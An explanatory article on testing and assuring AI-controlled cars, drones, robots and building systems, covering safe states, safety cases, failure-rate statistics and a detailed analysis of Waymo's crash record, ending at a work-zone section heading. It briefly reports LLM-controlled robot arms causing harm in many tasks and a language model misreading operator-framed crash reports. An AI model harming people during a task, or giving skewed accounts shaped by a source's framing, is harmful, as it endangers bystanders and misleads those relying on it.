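# Testing AI-based products in the physical world: cars, drones, robots and building systems

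## What changes when AI controls a physical system

Physical AI, or embodied AI, is artificial intelligence that senses its surroundings and acts on them through a machine. It steers driverless taxis, flies delivery drones, moves warehouse robots and runs the cooling plant of large buildings. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a combination of two older technologies: classical robots, many of which lack autonomy, and software agents, which reason and plan but have no body. Most robots are still of the classical kind. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, most of which repeat a single job, such as spray-painting cars. But self-driving taxis already operate in big cities, and four-legged robots have begun to patrol oil refineries.

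Assurance means justifying confidence that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence that others can inspect. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, largely by understanding in detail how each critical part works. AI products contain learned components, such as neural networks, whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing as rules. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that nobody yet understands the internals of such components well enough for the traditional method to work.

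### How the risks differ from a chatbot's

A person can usually check a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but a car carries out a wrong steering command within a fraction of a second. At 30 miles an hour, the car travels about 27 metres in the two seconds a passenger might need to notice the error and grab the wheel.

The harm is also harder to reverse. Engineers can usually undo a mistake in software, as *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) points out, whereas a robot's mistake can injure someone, break an object or wreck the robot. Whether a movement is a mistake may depend on what else is in the room. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), George Pappas, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto a hand. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's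 *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI* recalls a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger in 2022 by making a move, possibly a good one, while the child's hand was still in the way.

AI that controls a physical system can affect people who, unlike chatbot users, never chose to use it. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless car has not agreed to anything, has read no instructions and cannot turn the car off.

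AI that controls a physical system also has to interpret sensor data. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. The car carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and it had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. In the timeline that Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce, the software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then a vehicle again, and for about a second it switched between the two. In the last 2.6 seconds the label went from bicycle to unknown and back to bicycle. Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never established where she was heading.

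Hardware also wears. Brakes lose grip, lenses collect dirt, and chips alternate between running hot and sitting idle, so a machine is slightly different two years after it passed a test. No test set covers its surroundings, either. A tester can often evaluate a language model by fixing the inputs, the benchmark and the scoring rule. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) explains why this doesn't work for a physical machine, which relies on imperfect sensors and unreliable networks, shares its space with people, and can fail because a signal arrives late or an object blocks the view. Simulation helps, but models that behave well in a simulator often behave differently on real floors and roads, a problem roboticists call the "reality gap".

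Chatbots now differ less from AI that controls physical systems, because text-producing models also work as agents that run code and send messages without a person reading each step. Some of their actions, such as deleting an archive, can be as irreversible as physical damage. The same models have also begun to control robots, but their safety has been poor so far. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* cites a test in which six leading models, each controlling a robot arm, caused harm in 9% to 77% of tasks.

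The hazards of a physical product are easier to predict than those of a general-purpose language model. A car can fail in many ways, but it has a specific function, which is driving. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers can predict the hazards of a system with a specific function from that function and the place where it operates. With a general-purpose language model, they would have to consider everything that anyone might ask of it.

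### The basic terms, on one machine

One example is a cart that carries boxes across a warehouse. Its cameras feed a neural network that recognises people and shelves and picks a route. The design is ordinary, but the numbers below are invented. Tech Briefs describes the usual method for such robots, which track their distance from people and stop when someone gets too close.

A **hazard** is a state of the product and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as the cart rolling towards a worker whom the network has not detected. If the worker steps aside, the hazard passes without an accident. Engineers look for hazards before they build the product. In one established method, they go through each output of the system and consider what would happen if it came late, was wrong or never came.

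The **operating conditions**, which engineers call the "operational design domain", are the places, speeds, weather and tasks the product is approved for. For the cart, these might be dry indoor floors, speeds up to 1.5 metres per second, loads up to 200 kilograms, and only trained staff present. If a school class visits the warehouse, the cart is outside its operating conditions even though the cart itself hasn't changed.

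The **safe state** is the condition the product should enter when something goes wrong. For the cart, this means standing still with the brakes on.

A **safety function** is a function whose failure directly raises the risk of injury. Stopping for people is a safety function, but finding the shortest route is not. Engineers try to separate safety functions from other functions in the design so that the part needing the most scrutiny stays small.

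A **runtime monitor** is a separate, usually simpler, mechanism that watches a learned component in use and overrides it when a limit is about to be broken. On the cart, a laser scanner with its own line to the brakes can do the job. It stops the cart when anything at all comes within two metres ahead, and it has no need to tell a person from a pallet. Whether two metres is enough follows from school physics. With speed $v$, a delay $t$ before the brakes bite, and deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

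$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the cart stops in about 1.4 metres. If worn brakes halve the deceleration, it needs about 2.55 metres and hits the object that triggered the scanner. The monitor therefore also depends on assumptions about the brakes, floor and load. Engineers can write these down and measure them, which they cannot do for a network's learned representation of a person.

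Experts disagree about how much such monitors can do. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* calls for safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, including zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. Such limits suit a machine whose job is to avoid contact, but a specialist told Tech Briefs that a humanoid robot exists to touch things, so a rule against touching defeats its purpose. For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby find that a simple guard without machine learning brakes crudely and perhaps too often, while a guard that perceives traffic well enough to act smoothly needs machine learning itself and is therefore hard to assure.

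A **safety case** is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe in its operating conditions. Its claims form a tree. For a warehouse cart, the top claim is that the cart is acceptably safe in that warehouse. This rests on smaller claims: the scanner detects any obstacle within two metres, the brakes stop a full load within 1.4 metres, and monthly inspections catch brake wear before the stopping distance reaches two metres. Each of these rests on measurements or further claims. Critics can then challenge a specific claim. They might ask whether a scanner mounted at ankle height detects a worker leaning down from a ladder, and the manufacturer has to answer that or change the cart.

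According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026, with a safety case as its central requirement. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, and keep monitoring and reporting performance once the vehicles are in use, UN News (2026) reports.

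### The safe state depends on the machine

Bloomfield and Rushby separate safe failures from unsafe ones, and give a train coming to a halt as an example of a safe failure. Much of traditional machine safety follows this pattern by stopping the machine when there is doubt and cutting the power if necessary. This works for the cart, as long as it doesn't stop in front of a fire exit.

A car can also stop, but stopping in a fast lane creates a hazard. The United Nations rules call the state the car should reach a "mitigated risk condition". Some automated systems rely on a person to take over on request. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that if this person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself into that condition.

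A drone has no such option in the air. If it flies on rotors alone, it falls when they stop, so its safe state is on the ground. To get there, it has to keep flying and find a clear place to land.

Two-legged robots can also fall when they lose power. ISO, the international standards body, is drafting safety requirements for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need continuous control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* compares them with a fixed arm, which an operator can usually make safe by cutting the power. Cutting power to a walking humanoid causes a fall that may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. The standard for driverless warehouse trucks does not fit such robots well. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* finds that it has no clear place for balance recovery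 and falling.

Switching everything off in a building can be the worst choice, because people inside still need the fire alarm, the sprinkler pumps and the fans that clear smoke from the stairs. If AI software controls some of this equipment, the safe state is one in which the AI no longer controls it and the fire protection keeps working. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that a fire suppression system also adds hazards of its own, because it can fail.

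These differences determine how much of each system must keep working after a failure. The cart needs only its brakes. The drone needs its motors, its battery and some way to sense where the ground is. The humanoid needs its balance controller, and the building needs power and a second set of controls. The safety case should cover all of these requirements.

### Three audiences for an explanation

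People ask for explanations of an AI product's behavior at three points in time, and an explanation that helps at one point may be useless at another.

Before approval, an assessor such as a regulator or an independent testing body wants to know why the product will behave safely in situations that have not happened yet. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) describes a draft transparency standard that sets out what to give the assessor. The lowest level requires documents showing how the manufacturer checked the system. Higher levels may require the source code and, for learning systems, details of what the training data contained and where they came from. An assessor could accept a fairly limited account of the warehouse cart's neural network if the scanner and brakes cover the hazard. Where no simple monitor exists, the assessor has to examine the network itself.

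During use, an operator has only seconds to find out what the machine is doing and what it will do next. A panel that reads "stopped: object on left" is enough for the cart. Winfield and colleagues imagine a care robot that can answer "what would you do if I fell down?", so that its user learns what to expect. Under the definition of explainability in a 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, the information must come "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". The agency adds that details of a model's inner workings may help its developer but mean nothing to a pilot.

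An investigator needs a record after an accident, and Winfield and colleagues consider the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder essential in autonomous systems. The Uber timeline explains much of the crash through labels, times and a tracker that never settled, even though nobody worked out why the network confused a woman with a vehicle. An assessor trying to anticipate future accidents has no such record to work from.

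Other lists are longer. Winfield and colleagues add bystanders, who should at least be able to tell that a machine is autonomous, and lawyers, who draw on the investigators' findings. EASA includes developers. Both lists include the assessor, the operator and the investigator. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* also names these three among the audiences for the finished standard, IEEE 7001-2021.

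An explanation can also be fluent but false. Suppose the cart reports that it stopped for a person, when a loose plastic sheet had triggered the scanner. The operator accepts the explanation and misunderstands why the cart stopped. The draft standard therefore calls for honest information relevant to the actual causes of the system's behavior.

### Three kinds of control

The most familiar kind of control is a human override, such as a red button on the cart or a brake pedal in the car. It works only if someone is present, paying attention and quick enough. EASA classifies AI systems in aviation partly by whether a person can override them. In Level 1, the person takes every action. In Level 2, the system can act, but the person can override it at any time. In Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it from a distance or plays no part. Guidance that EASA (2026)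 put out for consultation covers Level 3, including operations with no human user present, where there may be no override.

An automatic fallback, such as the cart's scanner and brakes, takes the product to its safe state without waiting for anyone. It can act in milliseconds, but engineers must have foreseen the situation. In the Penn Engineering article, Alexander Robey, the lead author of the research it covers, says that shutting down at preset limits was often enough in the past because engineers could anticipate most risks. He thinks robots that take many kinds of input and respond to the world in real time need several layers of protection.

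An authority can order a product to be removed from use or corrected, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 and 2020. An order takes days or longer and tends to follow the first harm, but it reaches every copy. This matters for AI products because a fleet usually runs the same software, so a fault in one cart is probably a fault in all of them. The authority also has to hear about trouble before it can act, which is why the United Nations rules include reporting duties. Like the fallback, an order only works if the product has a safe state. An airline can park an aircraft, but a building owner who has to switch off an AI controller needs something else to run the fans.

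### What failure-free testing can prove

A robot that does the right thing 99% of the time is a technical feat, but if it makes 10,000 movements a day, it still makes 100 errors a day, as Rachman and colleagues calculate. Most of those errors may be harmless, such as a dropped box or a clumsy turn, but in a hospital a few would cause harm. To make only one error a day, the robot would have to get 99.99% of its movements right.

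How much testing would show that a robot is that good? Suppose that each movement fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ movements in a row all succeed is then $(1-p)^n$. Testers who want 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below $p$ choose $n$ so large that a robot failing at rate $p$ would get through without an error only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

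Taking logarithms gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$. For a failure rate of 1% the exact answer is 299 trials and the rule gives 300. The 95% is a statement about the test: a robot with a failure rate of $p$ or worse would pass it at most one time in twenty.

Under the rule, showing an error rate below one in 10,000 movements requires 30,000 movements without an error, which is three days' work. Showing a rate below one error a year requires about 11 million, or three years' work. In general, showing that a machine fails less than once in a given period requires three such periods without a failure, or about 4.7 periods if the test plan tolerates a single failure. The same rule determines what a driverless fleet can prove by driving, with miles in place of movements.

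For the rarest failures, the testing needed becomes impractically long. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the target for catastrophic failures in airliners, which is about one in a billion hours of flight. They apply a lenient rule of thumb, that a period without failure gives roughly even odds of another equally long, and still get around 115,000 years of testing. Reaching 95% confidence would take over 340,000 years.

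Even a feasible test proves something only if the trials fairly sample the operating conditions, the scoring is right, and the product stays the same, so a software update puts the result in doubt. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, which assesses industrial systems, warns that failures occur in unusual combinations of circumstances that ordinary sampling seldom includes. It proposes searching for those combinations, testing them far more often than they occur, and weighting each result by how common the situation really is. If testers make a dangerous situation a hundred times more common than in normal use, each failure in it counts as one hundredth of a failure. In simulated trials with a car's cruise control and a small drone, this method gave tighter limits on the failure rate than random testing did, though the limits are only as reliable as the simulator.

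Knowing the design also reduces the amount of testing needed. Bloomfield and Rushby show that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system contains no faults, $n$ hours without a failure support a forecast of about $10n$ more failure-free hours. A new product could then start on a small scale, with enough evidence for its first year, and use each year's record to justify the next. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to doing this on tests and mileage alone, and he is right that early users bear more of the risk. The method also requires that prior confidence. Engineers can have it in a laser scanner and a brake, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that they cannot have it in a neural network.

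Multiplying the failure rates of two detection systems gives their joint failure rate only if they fail independently, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that. If the cart's network and its scanner each miss a person once in 10,000 encounters, multiplying gives one joint miss in 100 million encounters. But a cloud of dust can blind the cameras and the scanner at the same time, so joint misses may be more common than that.

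## Waymo's crash record and what mileage can prove

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to prove that it kills fewer people per mile than human drivers. About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/p rule, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show a lower rate with 95% confidence. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not answer the question before the cars went into use.

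Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is nearly the full 275 million miles. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), so it must have passed 275 million about a week later. At least one death occurred before it reached that distance.

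### What the record shows about deaths

News and federal reports describe two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. On January 19, 2025, an empty Waymo was stopped at a red light in San Francisco with another car behind it. According to Waymo's account in Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, a speeding SUV then ran into both cars. The crash involved six vehicles in all, and one person died and five others suffered injuries. On September 14, 2025, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that another vehicle struck the motorcyclist less than a second later and that its driver fled.

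The Waymo car does not seem to have caused either crash. But leaving them out would be unfair unless the human figures also left out every death that a driver was involved in but did not cause. If both crashes count, Waymo's run without a fatal crash ended at roughly 50 million miles. More driving can make up for that, but with two fatal crashes the 3 in the 3/p rule becomes 6.3, and the RAND figure rises to 578 million miles.

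The RAND figure is also a poor match for a city taxi. It counts deaths per mile on all American roads, including freeways, whereas Waymo's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides a closer benchmark. This study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, counts 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles in the urban areas and years in which Waymo operated between 2021 and 2024. That is 2.2 drivers per 100 million miles, or about six over the distance Waymo has driven.

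Waymo has had two fatal crashes, where human drivers would have had about six. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. The 95% interval runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to about 20% more. If no third fatal crash occurs, the fleet will meet the threshold at about 286 million miles, less than a month after the June cut-off. With a third, it would need about 352 million. The human rate is approximate because it pools four urban areas in different proportions from Waymo's driving and does not include Atlanta.

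Waymo considers its mileage too small to support a separate claim about deaths, so it groups them with serious injuries. It also cites a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated car avoided all of the crashes when Waymo's software replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about how the software reacts, but it depends on how the crashes were reconstructed and cannot include kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

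### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the mileage can provide more evidence about them. The comparison is between crashes per mile for Waymo and for human drivers, but the two sets of records differ in what they contain, so Waymo makes several adjustments to make them comparable.

The first question is which crashes count. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and Waymo takes its crash data from those public reports. An injury crash is one in which anybody was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo, whoever was at fault. A serious-injury crash is one in which a police report classifies someone as incapacitated or killed. Waymo (2025) explains that it requests police reports because the figures for human drivers come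 from them too. If a report has not arrived by publication, Waymo marks the crash "unknown". It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, since police data would not count the car in either case.

The comparison no longer includes minor scrapes. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting, but only for some types of crash, and Waymo says no human crash data were collected under the same rule. Companies must still report crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, so the change does not affect the main results.

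Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A company that knows only its own cars' miles must use the per-driver rate. Across the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the 1.9 figure makes Waymo look much worse than it is.

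Waymo then adjusts for where its cars drive. It starts with police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, and weights each part of a county by the share of Waymo's driving done there. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. The benchmark for a taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be 4.8, because human drivers would average that rate if they split their driving the same way.

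Waymo also adjusts the human injury-crash rate for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records, so 68 recorded crashes represent 100 real ones, and the adjustment raises the human rate by 47%. Without it, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which airbags deploy. It acknowledges that underreporting probably varies from place to place, which a national estimate cannot capture.

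The comparison with human drivers depends most on these adjustments in San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, using police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland, get 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes raises that to 1.87. The remaining factor of 3.6 presumably comes mostly from the city's dense streets and the weight Waymo gives them. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the same correction alone brings the IIHS rates almost exactly to Waymo's benchmarks (1.96 against 1.95, and 2.54 against 2.49). The San Francisco benchmark matters because the city accounts for over half of the injury crashes that Waymo's method expects of human drivers. The weighting affects the size of Waymo's advantage there, but Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is still 64% below the unweighted 1.87.

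Finally, the human benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. Its results therefore don't show how safe its cars are on freeways, where they have repeatedly driven into work zones.

### The results by type of crash

Over the 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. For injury crashes, that is 0.67 per million miles against 3.77, or 841 fewer crashes. The reduction varies a lot by type:

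| Injury crashes by type | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
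| Other types | 20 | 3 | −85% |

Crashes at intersections account for nearly half of the total reduction. Rear-end crashes have fallen least and now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, the other driver hits the Waymo. In the IIHS data, Teoh and colleagues found two crashes in which a driverless Waymo ran into the car ahead and 13 in which another car hit the Waymo from behind. Per mile, Waymos ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often, though with so few crashes the second difference could be due to chance.

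The IIHS figures give no sign that other drivers hit Waymos from behind more often per mile than they hit one another, as might happen if Waymos braked abruptly. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, told a Senate committee that about 80% of Waymo's reported crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% nationally, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. That share can be high even when the rate of rear-end crashes is not, because if a fleet nearly eliminates crashes at intersections, the remaining types make up more of the total.

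In Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, the journalist Kai Williams reviewed the federal reports on 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. Williams notes that many of them involved serious mistakes by other drivers. In one, a pickup truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

### How certain the serious-injury figure is

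The 95% reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo gives the exact figure as 94.82%, or 55 fewer crashes. If human drivers would have had $E$ serious crashes, then $0.9482E = 55$, so $E$ is about 58 and Waymo had three. The city percentages imply that two were in San Francisco and one was in the Phoenix area. Both known fatal crashes meet the definition of a serious crash and match these locations, so they are probably two of the three. If so, there was at most one more fatal crash by June 2026, unless Waymo was still waiting for a police report.

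Three crashes could be a lucky draw from a higher underlying rate. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, shows how much higher. The upper limit of the 95% interval is the average count $\mu$ at which a fleet would have three crashes or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

$$e^{-\mu}\left(1+\mu+\frac{\mu^2}{2}+\frac{\mu^3}{6}\right)=0.025$$

The solution, 8.77, is the upper limit. The lower limit, at which three or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time, is 0.62. The two limits are about 15% and 1% of the human number, 58, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%.

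This interval treats the 58 as exact. The human crash records are large enough that chance hardly affects the benchmark, but a wrong adjustment could skew it. The benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the interval to include the possibility that the fleet is no better than human drivers. No single adjustment that outsiders can check changes the benchmark by nearly that much.

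The count of three may still change. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver was taken to hospital with serious injuries, according to the report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. This crash is apparently not among the three, since Waymo's edition with data to December 2025 already implied that number. If the police also classify the injury as serious, the total becomes four and the reduction becomes 93%. At least three more crashes with reported serious injuries followed between July and October. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a car that hit a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo. Under Waymo's rules, such a crash counts against the company because the worst injury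 in the whole sequence decides the category.

### Checks by insurers and outside researchers

Teoh and colleagues removed the driverless crashes that a person would not have reported, instead of raising the human numbers to include unreported crashes. They reduced 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents, then dropped those on private property, those with a human at the wheel and those that were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

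Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of these crashes over 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is a 68% reduction, with an interval from 60% to 75%. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common. The reduction in all police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, where the comparison with the whole urban area puts Waymo at a disadvantage. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

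The 68% figure does not contradict Waymo's 82%, since it covers crashes of all severities and an earlier period. It is probably also cautious, because Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" against Waymo, and the federal data record police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they judged reportable. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

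Insurance claims don't depend on what people report to the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared third-party liability claims, in which someone demands payment for harm the car allegedly caused, for Waymo's cars and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) recounts that Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles. These rates were 88% and 92% lower than those for human drivers in the same areas. Because there were only two injury claims, the exact confidence interval for the 92% reduction is wide, from roughly 71% to 99%.

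All three methods point the same way, but they share some of their inputs. Waymo supplied the mileage for all of them and helped write the insurance study. Its staff also write the crash descriptions that the IIHS work depends on. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read such descriptions for all driverless companies. The damage records showed 26 crashes in which the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model recognised only seven of them. Jang thinks the operators' framing influenced the model's answers. Human readers may do better, but critics, according to Quartz, want more independent evaluation, and that is reasonable. An independent count of miles and standardised damage codes would help most.

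### Empty cars and average drivers

A driverless taxi is often empty, and a crash can then injure only people outside it. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Of those 31, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with someone aboard.

Jang measured how much empty cars affect the injury rate, using 167 driverless crashes from all companies between 2021 and 2024 that met a severity threshold. Someone was injured in 28.1% of them, compared with 65.6% of comparable crashes involving human drivers, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When the driverless car had a passenger aboard, the share was 43.8% and the gap shrank to 21.8 points, so empty cars explain about 42% of the original gap.

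Jang compares the severity of crashes, while Waymo compares crashes per mile, so Jang's 42% can't simply be taken off Waymo's reduction. As a rough conversion, if every Waymo had carried someone, and crashes had led to injuries as often as they did in Jang's occupied cars, Waymo's injury rate would rise by a factor of 43.8/28.1, from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles. The reduction would then be 72% instead of 82%. Passenger trips may differ from empty ones in route and time of day, so the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

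Waymo concedes that empty cars account for part of the benefit, but argues that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82%. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety disputes this, saying that rear and passenger-side airbags often don't deploy when the seat is empty. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists, which show reductions of 93% and 86%, are better evidence because empty seats in a car don't protect people outside it.

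Teoh and colleagues point out that empty trips also add traffic, which could offset some of the gain. But at 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, the taxis would need to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replace before injury crashes increased.

Another objection is that the human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so beating them is easier than beating a sober, attentive driver. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on real roads, where such drivers exist, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. The insurance study includes a somewhat harder comparison, with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment. Against them, Waymo's reductions were still 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. The average driver seems the right comparison for deciding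 whether to allow the taxis, but it doesn't show whether the cars make mistakes that a careful driver would avoid.

The comparison only partly controls for weather and time of day. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in it. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but public mileage data do not separate night from day. This may bias the comparison against Waymo, since 41% of its crashes in the IIHS data happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes.

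### New software, new cities and other companies

Waymo's miles come from several generations of software and hardware. Waymo pools them because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group, and notes that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown quickly. Pooled data can measure the service's record so far, but cannot establish that a version released last week is as safe as earlier ones. In the pricing paper, Jang describes each software release as an abrupt change in risk, unlike the slow change in a population of human drivers, and insurers' usual methods cannot account for such abrupt changes.

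Human drivers would have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's routes, so a new software version would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it has a lower rate. That would take less than a month if the whole fleet switched at once. For deaths, the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation would take 16 months, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software again by then. Outsiders cannot check even the serious-injury rate for each version, because Waymo publishes its mileage by city, not by software version.

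Waymo says it does not rely on the crash record to approve a release. It tests each candidate against acceptance criteria and argues in a safety case that the remaining risk is reasonable. It then uses the crash record to check whether that process has been working. This is a sensible use of mileage, and it means confidence in a new version can be no better than the tests done before release. A good record is evidence that the team and its methods are sound, but a bad change can still get through.

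Moving to a new city changes the operating conditions. Jang tested how well the crash rate in three cities predicts the rate in a fourth, using 648 reported Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles from June 2025 to April 2026. Most of the crashes were probably minor. The predictions were often far off. San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin together had 7.4 reported crashes per million miles. Applied to Phoenix, that rate predicts about 345 crashes, but there were 134. A prediction could just as easily be too low, which is more dangerous because the new city would then have more crashes than expected.

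A model that allows for differences between cities does better, but its predictions are still very uncertain for places where Waymo has no record. Jang's 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 8.3 reported crashes per million miles for Boston, and from 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. The midpoints, around one crash per million miles, are hard to trust because they are lower than the rate in any of the four cities in the data, so the width of the intervals is the more useful result.

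Atlanta offers a real test, and the early results are good. In its first 5.4 million miles there, Waymo had 86% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer airbag crashes than the human benchmark. It also had no serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. The absence of serious-injury crashes proves little, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would also have none about 30% of the time. Carol Flannagan, who studies road safety at the University of Michigan, sees the consistency across cities as support for the conclusions. That consistency is a reason to expect good results in the next warm city with well-mapped streets, but a much weaker reason to expect them in a city with icy winters.

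Waymo's record is least useful for judging other companies' cars, which have their own software, sensors and pre-release tests. Teoh and colleagues identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a former competitor, and ten involving Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Even studies of "driverless cars" may be almost entirely about one company. In its federal crash reports, Waymo enters "none" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. When Jang selected the crashes from 2021 to 2024 marked "none", 455 of the 456 were Waymo's.

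## Waymo's repeated failures at freeway work zones

Waymo's crash statistics leave out freeways. Between April and November 2026, its cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times. After the first 13 incidents, Waymo recalled the cars, changed the software and returned to the freeways, but by October its cars were entering closed lanes again.

### From the first entries to the California order

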